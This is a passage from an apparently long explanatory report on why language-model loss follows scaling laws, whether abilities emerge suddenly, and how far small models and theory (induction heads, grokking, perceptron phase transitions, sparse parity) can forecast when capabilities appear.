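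When the directions representing different features overlapped little, the model stored only the most common features. Its loss was the total frequency of the features it left out, which followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When the directions overlapped strongly, the model stored every feature slightly imperfectly. Squared overlaps between many directions shrink in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, so the loss fell in inverse proportion to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of openly available language models showed strong overlap, and their loss fell with width as a power law with an exponent near 1.

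The result also roughly fits Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If a designer adds layers in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so one over the width scales as N^(−1/3). The fitted formula has N^(−0.34). That is a good match for such a simple argument, though the fitted exponent had been public for three years by then.

Other explanations put more weight on the data. In one of them, the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, October 2026) solves a toy language model that predicts each word from the one before it. The model's loss depends on the width of the network, the size of the vocabulary and how much more common some words are than others. Enoch and Dohmatob suggest that these uneven frequencies may explain scaling more generally, whereas Liu and colleagues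 found that frequencies hardly matter once overlap is strong. Both accounts produce power laws, so observing a power law doesn't show which is right. Enoch and Dohmatob say that first-principles explanations "remain limited even in simple settings".

### An exponent predicted from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated a scaling exponent from two properties of the training text and then checked it. They considered models with enough size and compute that only the amount of text limited them.

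One property is how much knowing the preceding tokens helps predict the next one. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens known. The other is how quickly the statistical connection between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, its strength falls as n^(−β).

A model has to find these connections in a finite sample. In P tokens of text, random noise is about P^(−1/2), so the model can detect a connection over distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that. The longest useful distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty shows that the loss above its floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within the useful distance, and the team's measurements on short contexts supported this assumption.

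For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141 ± 0.025. They adjusted nothing to match the learning curves, which they then measured by training models from scratch on different amounts of each dataset. The measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within the errors, for up to ten of the first twelve points on the TinyStories curve and for all eight points on the WikiText curve.

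This is the kind of result a theory of scaling needs, and it is better evidence than a match found afterwards. The prediction still depends partly on trained models, which the team used to estimate γ, although several kinds of model gave consistent values. The error is also larger than it looks, because it means that for WikiText, halving the loss above the floor could take anywhere from about 65 to 390 times as much text.

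The theory contains thresholds. On TinyStories, a model needs about 3.4 times as much text to make use of tokens twice as far back. But nobody has worked out which tasks become possible at which distance. The tests also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than a hundred thousand at once. As Cagnetta and colleagues say, it is still an open question whether the theory holds at that scale.

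In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review the field and conclude that no framework can robustly predict scaling exponents in advance from the data and network design across realistic settings. They call such a prediction the decisive test for any theory of scaling, and they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as a step towards it. They are optimists who expect answers to questions like this one within a decade, so their negative conclusion deserves some weight.

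### From loss to a task, and from a task to the world

A fitted curve describes well how loss depends on compute, and several theories partly explain this relationship. No theory explains how task scores depend on loss. Researchers have predicted scores on particular tasks from loss or compute, with mixed success, by fitting curves to earlier scores on the same task or similar ones.

Decent evidence suggests that loss measures something general. Kaplan and colleagues found that as a model improved on the kind of text it was trained on, it improved roughly in step on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia. Chinchilla, which had a lower predicted loss than Gopher, also did better on most tasks. These results support expecting lower loss to usually help, but they don't provide a way to calculate whether a model with a loss of 1.85 could find a bug that a model with a loss of 1.90 would miss.

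Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory to close this gap by itself. They compare their theory to physics, the study of mechanisms inside a trained network to biology, and the study of capabilities to psychology, which they place farthest from their own work. So even a complete theory of the exponents might not predict when AI will cross a capability threshold.

Loss also measures only pretraining, and a finished system's capabilities depend on much else. Reasoning before answering and a change of settings both raised scores on the ARC-AGI tests, but a formula for pretraining loss has no term for either.

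No theory or empirical fit links task scores to real-world effects reliably enough to be used the way developers use scaling laws. A company deciding whether to give a job to an AI system will care about the system's price, how often it fails, who notices when it does, and how much of the job the test left out. Some of these factors have little to do with the model, and even a perfect forecast of its test score would leave most of them uncertain.

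### What a small exponent does to a date

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold every year and that some ability will appear when the power-law part of the loss has halved. If the exponent for compute is 0.05, halving that part takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Reaching that much would take 8.6 years.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a much shorter wait. Halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 12 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so it has to rise about 90-fold, which takes 2.8 years. This corresponds to a compute exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154. Using this exponent instead of 0.05 shortens the wait by almost six years.

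It would be a mistake, though, to read 8.6 years as the pessimistic answer and 2.8 as the optimistic answer to one question. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so the part that halves is the whole loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, it is only the part above 1.69. For Chinchilla, halving that part would bring the loss from 1.94 to about 1.81, a fall of just over 6%. At an exponent of 0.05, a fall of 6% in the whole loss takes only about four times the compute, or some ten months. For this target, the formula that seemed slower is the faster one. (The two teams used different text, so their losses aren't strictly comparable.)

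The floor matters just as much for a specific target. Suppose an ability required a loss of 1.90, and a developer scaled up from Chinchilla by shrinking both terms in the same proportion. Four fits of the same formula, all using runs from the same set of experiments, give very different estimates of the compute required. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the developer needs about three times the compute, or eight months. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, it takes about 36 times, or a little over two years. Under the fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the target is impossible to reach because the floor is 1.905. The same software with a slightly different measure of error puts the floor at 1.893, and reaching the target takes more than a million times the compute.

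Better experiments could narrow that range, but they wouldn't identify the loss that a given ability requires, which is still unknown. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies a wait of about fourteen months for an ability that requires removing a quarter of the loss above the floor, and more than five and a half years for one that requires removing three quarters.

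## Why can an ability appear suddenly while average error falls smoothly?

A language model's loss averages its error over many predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns individual skills suddenly. A test score calculated from those predictions can also jump even though every prediction improves gradually. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds, and more than one may be true of the same ability. Forecasters need to know which explanations apply, because small models show signs of some kinds of jump but may show none of others.

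### Scoring whole answers

Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits, and each digit is one token. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the share of correct answers rises from 0.03% to 1%, 8% and 33%. On a chart of correct answers, the model appears to learn addition suddenly, though its accuracy per digit rose by the same amount at each step.

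Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many published jumps arose in this way. One line of algebra connects the effect to the loss. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting n tokens right in a row is

accuracy ≈ e^(−n × loss).

Even if the loss falls along a smooth power law, accuracy on long answers will stay near zero and then rise sharply. Multiple-choice tests create jumps differently, because the usual score gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. A model that raises its probability for that option from 5% to 24% may therefore gain nothing.

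The team tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer. By that measure the models improved steadily with size.

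They also added more questions to the test. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. With enough questions, every model in the family scored above chance even when only exact answers counted, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

Many of the claimed examples came from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of a jump. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei, the lead author of the original paper on emergence, had listed by hand. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because they would then also account for most of the genuine jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models.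 On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which is based on the squared error in the model's probabilities.

Researchers have deliberately produced a sudden jump by changing how they measured performance. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

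*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the published abilities have evaporated, and notes that the BIG-Bench analysis set a notably stringent cut-off for calling a result emergent. Exact match is a harsh metric, but it can reflect what users need. Someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct, so a model's usefulness can jump even if nothing inside the model does. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether human judgment has thresholds of this kind. They also say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

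If scoring produces the jump, forecasters can use small models to predict it, whether or not the ability should be called "emergent". They can measure the probability that small models give to each correct token, extend that trend to larger models, and convert the result into an expected rate of exactly correct answers. This method requires a task with a known right answer, so it doesn't work for tasks such as writing a good business plan.

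### Twenty steps in a row

Some tasks are all-or-nothing whatever metric a researcher picks. Suppose a system has to take 20 steps to fix a program, and any mistake ruins the result. By the same arithmetic as for the digits, raising its per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.99 raises its success rate from 1% to 82%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 1% | 0.01% |
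| 0.90 | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

A forecaster who knows the per-step accuracy exactly still needs the number of steps. To succeed half the time, a system can afford an error rate of about 6.7% per step over 10 steps, 3.4% over 20 and 1.7% over 40. Suppose errors halved every 2.8 years, as the loss above the floor would under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula if compute grew fivefold a year. Somebody who counted 10 steps in a task that has 20 would be almost three years early. (Nobody has shown that errors on real tasks fall at this rate, so the figure only indicates how much the count matters.)

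It is often unclear what counts as a step. A system may find a shortcut or correct an earlier mistake, in which case multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates its chance of finishing. Mistakes may also cluster, with a system failing every step when it misunderstands the task and rarely failing when it understands it. Researchers can instead infer an effective number of steps from how often a system finishes the task. If it gets 90% of individual steps right and finishes 12% of tasks, the task behaves as though it had 20 independent steps. This requires observing a few successes, which may take thousands of attempts.

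### Skills learned one at a time

The explanations so far assume that the model itself improves smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume instead that the jumps are real and that the smoothness comes from averaging over a great many of them.

In the quantization model of neural scaling, knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some pieces help with far more predictions than others, and a well-trained network acquires the most useful ones first. The k-th piece helps on a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness drops off. If a network has the first n pieces, its avoidable loss, meaning the loss above its floor, comes from the pieces it lacks. Adding up k^−(α+1) over every k above n shows that this loss is proportional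 to n^−α, which is a power law. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, so avoidable loss also follows a power law in network size.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that networks can behave this way. Each input consisted of a label for one of 500 subtasks and a string of 100 bits. Each subtask used three particular bits, and the network had to output whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the 100th subtask came up about 630 times less often than the first. The average loss fell roughly as a power law when the researchers added data or made the network larger. But the loss on any single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

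If a network must see some fixed number of examples before it acquires a skill, a skill that is ten times rarer in the data needs ten times as much data. Someone could estimate that number from common skills that small models already have, and then calculate when a rarer skill should appear. Michaud and colleagues mention this possibility. Such a forecast would give warning while every score on the rare skill was still at chance. The same assumption would explain why some benchmark scores jump and others climb gradually. A score jumps if the benchmark depends on one skill, or on several of about the same frequency, and climbs gradually if the skills vary widely in frequency.

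The evidence from real language models is weaker. The team looked at about 10 million predictions by Pythia, a series of openly available models of different sizes trained on the same text. The loss dropped at a single model size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this by assuming that most predictions draw on many skills, but it is then hard to refute because it can fit both sharp and gradual curves.

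They also tried to count the skills. They took 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that would adjust its parameters in similar ways, assuming that such predictions relied on the same skill. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the measured scaling exponent implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so anything from about −0.9 to −1.3 would have counted as agreement.

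Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model but describes networks as learning the pieces gradually and in parallel. If so, the order might still be predictable from frequency, but no skill would appear suddenly. The exponents don't settle whether learning is discrete. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually predicts too slow an improvement with training steps.

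### Circuits that form during training

In a few cases, researchers have found what changes inside a network when it abruptly acquires a skill. Transformers contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it processes the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears.

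Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked these heads through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022). They found that models of every size with more than one layer gained most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts, in a short window early in training. The number of induction heads rose sharply in the same window. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a text than early in it, comparing the 500th token with the 50th, according to a Bau Lab course page.

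The average loss curve was smooth except for a small bump. Olsson and colleagues checked that the bump didn't coincide with a scheduled adjustment to the training settings, and small models trained on different text went through the same change. The losses on single tokens revealed much more. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse at predicting a token where the text departed from an earlier pattern, as one would expect of a model that has just learned to copy.

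This is a convincing account of a jump, but it gives little warning. The heads and the ability appeared together, so a researcher watching the heads would have learned about the change as it happened. (For a simplified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, do find a rule for the timing: the wait grows with the square of the length of the context.)

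In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on small sets of problems generated by simple mathematical rules. Some networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. With much more training, they reached perfect scores on new examples too. The smaller the training set, the more training this took.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the long wait in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by analysing networks that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle. Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the rotation mechanism was present at any earlier moment. They found that the network first memorised its examples. Then the rotation mechanism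 grew gradually, while the score on new examples hardly moved. Finally, the network shed the memorised answers, and the score rose sharply.

So modular addition has a quantity that rises steadily while the score is flat, which is what a forecaster wants. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and only then apply them to earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure because they had a network that had already grokked, whereas Fermi knew before he built his pile that R²/A would reach zero at the threshold.

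The delay in grokking also depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that learned from images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur, and eliminated it on the mathematical tasks where it does. They trace it to a mismatch between how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the network's parameters. Another account treats grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits that account with predicting two further effects that researchers then confirmed, including ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalise. These are real successes for theory, but they concern tiny networks on tasks whose solution people already understood.

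### The luck of the training run

A network starts training with random numbers as its weights and processes its data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, so they can't distinguish the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on tasks including addition. For addition, they trained 200 networks at each size, identical except for the random seed. The digits were written in reverse order, with hints to help align them. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

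As the networks grew, the share of successful ones rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained a single network at each size would probably have seen a jump at a size that depended on luck, so different laboratories could easily report different thresholds. For example, if the chance of success were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, a series with one network per size would have a 27% chance of first succeeding at the second size, 32% at the third and 22% at the fourth.

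There was also a true threshold, but it came earlier. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. As the researchers added layers, the first successes came at three layers, well before the depth at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Researchers who trained only one model at each size would usually miss it, because most runs at that depth still failed.

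The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the model's worst token, so harsh scoring did not cause the split. They got a similar result with two larger models from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They couldn't afford to train dozens of language models from scratch, so they scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer and retrained each model from 80 seeds on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or more. All the runs of the model with 1.5 billion parameters reached at least about 25%.

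Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the successful runs had mostly learned to answer in the required format, which is a modest ability. The result is still a clear demonstration, because the overall training loss of the same 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster. Average error didn't distinguish the models that could answer multiple-choice questions from those that couldn't.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for when each model began to succeed at a task during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one test the model read a sequence of tokens that ended in 9, followed by the same sequence without its last token, and had to supply the 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded by the end of training,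 but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

When a model did learn it, the probability it gave to the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved checkpoint and the next. That counts against the mirage argument for this ability, since probability is a continuous measure. (The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within a thousand steps out of 143,000.)

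To test what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 influential heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the last one that couldn't. This recovered most of the improvement. Evidently the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything the task required except the right attention patterns.

To find out what makes a pattern hard to learn, the researchers used artificial tasks where they already knew the correct pattern. In one task, the model had to discover which input bits determined each output bit. It always succeeded with 8 input bits. With 32, it almost always failed after 10,000 training steps unless each output bit depended on just one input bit or on all of them. In another task, the model had to learn the rule by which a row of coloured cells changes over time. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With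 longer rows, it stayed flat for longer and then dropped, and with 512 cells it did not drop within 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps at every row length.

Here the same skill can appear smoothly, suddenly or not at all within a given amount of training, depending on the length of the context. A forecaster could use this only for tasks where someone can specify the correct attention pattern, and ordinary language has no single correct pattern. All the language models in the study also had fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities behave the same way.

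### Trends that cancel

A flat score can also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined the results of 56 language models on MMLU. They sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the weaker models did on each, measured by the probability those models assigned to the right answer rather than by whether they answered correctly.

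Performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose as training compute increased. Performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again. Over a wide range of compute, the decline in one group roughly offset the rise in the other, so the overall score hardly changed. Once performance on the easiest questions began its second rise, both groups were improving, and the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six sets of questions.

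A question from the hardest group shows how a model can get worse as it learns. The question is in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". The smaller models gave it an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't". A model that had learned no physics would do better by guessing at random. A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation favors the wrong answer, and a still better model interprets the question correctly.

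Small models may get some of the easy questions right by accident. One question asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people know. The small models' probabilities fall steadily from 44% for the first option to 9% for the last, which looks more like a bias toward early options than knowledge of the answer. If so, scores on such questions would drop as models lost the bias, without any loss of real ability. Wu and Lo suggest that the drop instead reflects a known tendency of networks to do worse on new data at intermediate sizes before improving again.

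If this explanation is right, the flat stretch contains information that forecasters can use. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and the combined curve captured the later rise fairly well. But they had identified the threshold by eye from the full set of results, and used it to decide which models to include. Their result therefore shows that one can predict the rise from models below the threshold when the threshold is already known, but not that a forecaster in the middle of the flat stretch would have known the rise was about to start.

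### Which jumps could small models reveal?

A forecaster can begin by rescoring the small models' existing answers with a finer measure. If the probability of the correct answer rises steadily with model size while the original score stays flat, the jump comes from the scoring or from the task needing several correct steps in a row. Such a jump is predictable in principle, because the small models can already do part of the task and a formula relates that partial ability to success on the whole task. If the finer measure is also flat, sorting the questions by difficulty may uncover opposing trends that cancel out in the average. These trends can show that a rise is possible, but nobody has derived the point at which performance on the easy questions changes direction.

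Forecasting is harder when every measure of performance is flat. The quantization model would still allow a forecast based on how often a skill helps predict the next word in the training data. Counting this is feasible for a skill like continuing a number sequence. It is hard to see how anyone would count the sentences where skill at running a research project helps, and a project surely takes many skills. The count is also of little use for predicting abilities that a system acquires after pretraining.

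When chance determines whether a model gains an ability, experiments on small models can at best give the probability that a larger one will have it. Researchers can train many small models from different random seeds, find the few that gain the ability early, and track how their share grows with model size. This is a better signal than one flat curve. But a company that trains a single very large model still can't be sure whether that model will have the ability, even if it knows that exactly 60% of such models would.

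A jump that depends on a new internal mechanism is the hardest kind to predict from smaller models. Researchers can look for induction heads in any new model because they know what an induction head is, but nobody can build a progress measure for a mechanism that no network has yet formed. Small models may also be unable to form the mechanism. The sudden gain in in-context learning occurred only in models with more than one layer, and no one-layer network learned to add the longer numbers. A researcher who had trained only one-layer transformers could have made them wider and wider and measured everything inside them without finding a trend that led to either ability.

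## In which learning systems can the moment of change be calculated?

In a few simple learning systems, researchers can calculate when an ability will appear. The oldest example is the binary perceptron, a network with one output and N weights, each either +1 or −1. Its input is a row of N numbers that are also +1 or −1. The network multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" has to work out those weights from the labelled examples. As the number of examples per weight rises past about 1.25, the best possible student goes from making many errors on new inputs to making none.

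### Why the student suddenly gets everything right

Counting the students that still fit the examples shows why the jump happens. Suppose there are 1,000 weights. About 10^182 possible students have 85% of them right. Each of these students disagrees with the teacher on about 25% of random inputs, so each new example eliminates about a quarter of those left. After 1,000 examples, the expected number left is about 10^55. After 1,500, it is about 10^−8, so almost certainly none are left.

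The same calculation works for students that are closer to the teacher or further from it.

| Weights the student has right | Disagreement with the teacher on new inputs | Examples per weight that eliminate the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 33% | 1.39 |
| 85% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 95% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 99% | 6% | 0.85 |

Students with 99% of the weights right disappear early because there are few to begin with, even though each example eliminates only 6% of them. Students with 85% right last longest because there are so many of them. When they are gone, no students are left between them and the teacher, so in this rough count the error falls from about a quarter straight to zero. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes such jumps as a competition between training error and entropy, which here means the number of possible weight settings. The teacher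 fits perfectly but is only one setting, and the poor students outnumber it until the examples have eliminated them all.

The count puts the threshold too high because a few unusual sets of examples leave a huge number of wrong students, which raises the average. Physicists instead estimated the typical number, using a method that nobody could fully justify. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) were among those who found the jump this way, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the threshold as 1.245 examples per weight, and *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives it as 1.249.

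Mathematicians took much longer to confirm it. Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that, at 2.08 examples per weight, the teacher is almost surely the only perceptron that fits the examples. Lyuu and Rivin lowered the figure to 1.448 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. This is the value at which the simple count above reaches zero. Barbier and colleagues proved the physicists' formula 28 years after the first papers.

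### When the data suffice but training fails

A learner may fail to find the answer even when the examples determine it. Barbier and colleagues analysed an efficient algorithm designed for this kind of problem and calculated that it learns the teacher's weights only above 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples determine the weights, but the researchers knew of no efficient method that could find them and suspected that none exists.

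Kinzel describes a similar delay in a student trained with a lot of random noise. The change depends on the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level. Perfect learning becomes the favoured state when this ratio reaches 1.69, but the student can stay stuck in a poor state until it reaches 2.08, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Someone who calculated only the first value would expect the change too early.

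Small changes to the problem can move the jump or remove it. Barbier and colleagues find that the error falls smoothly if the weights can take a continuous range of values and some are zero. But in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) calculated the error for larger networks, with many hidden units between the input and the output, and found a sudden drop with both binary and continuous weights.

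Barbier and colleagues also studied a teacher whose answer depends only on whether the weighted total is far from zero, in either direction. The data determine this teacher's weights from 1 example per weight, but their algorithm does no better than guessing below 1.36 examples per weight and succeeds completely only above 1.566. They also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on this problem, and even with far more examples it learned the rule only approximately. The calculated threshold therefore sets a minimum on the data needed by a learner that isn't built for the problem, but doesn't predict when that learner will succeed. The calculations also assume random inputs, a very large network and a learner that is given the form of the rule.

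### Finding the bits that matter

In the sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of n bits and must predict whether the number of ones among k of them is odd or even, without being told which k bits matter. With 50 bits, 3 of which matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. About 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right set, since each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. Finding that set is much harder, because a guess with two of the three bits right predicts the answer no better than a guess with none right.

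In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which only 2, 3 or 4 mattered. With large enough batches and a suitable learning rate, every kind solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the length of the string and k is the number of bits that matter. If that power is exactly k, doubling n multiplies the number of steps by 4 when two bits matter, by 8 when three do and by 16 when four do. This growth rate is close to the best that a broad class of learning methods can achieve.

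The score usually stayed at chance for most of training and then improved quickly. None of a million runs finished almost at once, although a few should have if the networks were searching at random for the answer. The time a run took also depended much more on its starting weights than on which examples it was trained on.

According to Barak and colleagues, even at the start, training pushes slightly differently on the weights attached to the relevant bits than on the others. Each step adds to the difference, but the answers don't improve until the difference is large. They proved that an idealised network trained in tiny steps spends almost all the time before it succeeds with an error of 49% or higher. A forecaster who watched only the error during that time would see almost no progress, although the weights were moving steadily towards the solution.

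In the rule for training time, the measured power got worse on longer strings, so a forecast extrapolated from short strings would put the change too early.

### One formula for five skills

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a task with many subtasks, each a parity problem on its own set of bits, and showed that networks learn common skills first. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for when each skill appears.

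In their simplified model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for the two layers of a network. Training changes each number in proportion to the other, so a skill that is barely present grows slowly, and its growth speeds up as it gets stronger. Growth then slows as the skill nears completion and there is less error left to correct. If s is the share of the skill learned so far, s₀ its starting value and p the skill's frequency in the data, then after training for a time T,

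s = 1 / (1 + (1/s₀ − 1)e^(−λpT)),

where λ depends on the learning rate and the size of the target output. The skill is half learned when

T = ln(1/s₀ − 1) / (λp).

The waiting time is therefore inversely proportional to frequency. The main experiment had five skills, whose frequencies fell as 1 over their rank to the power 1.6. The second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. As in Michaud and colleagues' account, many such sudden gains add up to a smooth fall in the average loss.

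A real network learns more slowly than the simplified model, which has every skill built in, because it has to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on one skill and had to slow the formula down by a factor of 22 to match it. With that single correction, the formula predicted fairly well when the network would begin to learn each of the five skills. They also trained a transformer on five skills whose frequencies fell more steeply. The time each skill took to reach 5% of full strength again grew with rank as the formula predicted.

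They treated the amount of data the same way. The network needed about 800 examples of a skill to learn it. That means about 1,350 examples in total for the most common of the five skills and about 17,700 for the rarest. The network also needed about four hidden units per skill.

The fit was worse in other respects. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, because several of its units contributed and some were slow. With too few examples of a skill, it learned less than the formula predicted, so the jump was sharper. When the number of units limited learning, results varied widely between runs, because a network sometimes used its units for a rare skill and missed a common one.

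All five skills were also equally difficult, since each depended on three bits. If training time grows as n to the power k, as Barak and colleagues' results suggest, a skill that depends on four bits out of 32 would take about 32 times as long to learn as one that depends on three. Knowing how often a skill comes up would then be of little use without knowing how hard it is. Nam and colleagues also had to watch a network learn one skill before they could predict the second to fifth.

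### A formula for induction heads

Language models provide one case where a short formula describes the timing of a change in networks trained on ordinary text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, the attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before induction heads start to form was about

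U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula puts the change at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Raising the batch size to 512 sequences lowers the number of updates to about 780 but raises the number of tokens to 410 million. Because larger batches mean fewer updates but more tokens before the change, forecasters have to specify which they are counting.

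Model size made no significant difference in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, and the formula still fitted well when the researchers repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds. But they estimated its constants from the observed timings instead of deriving them from a theory of attention.

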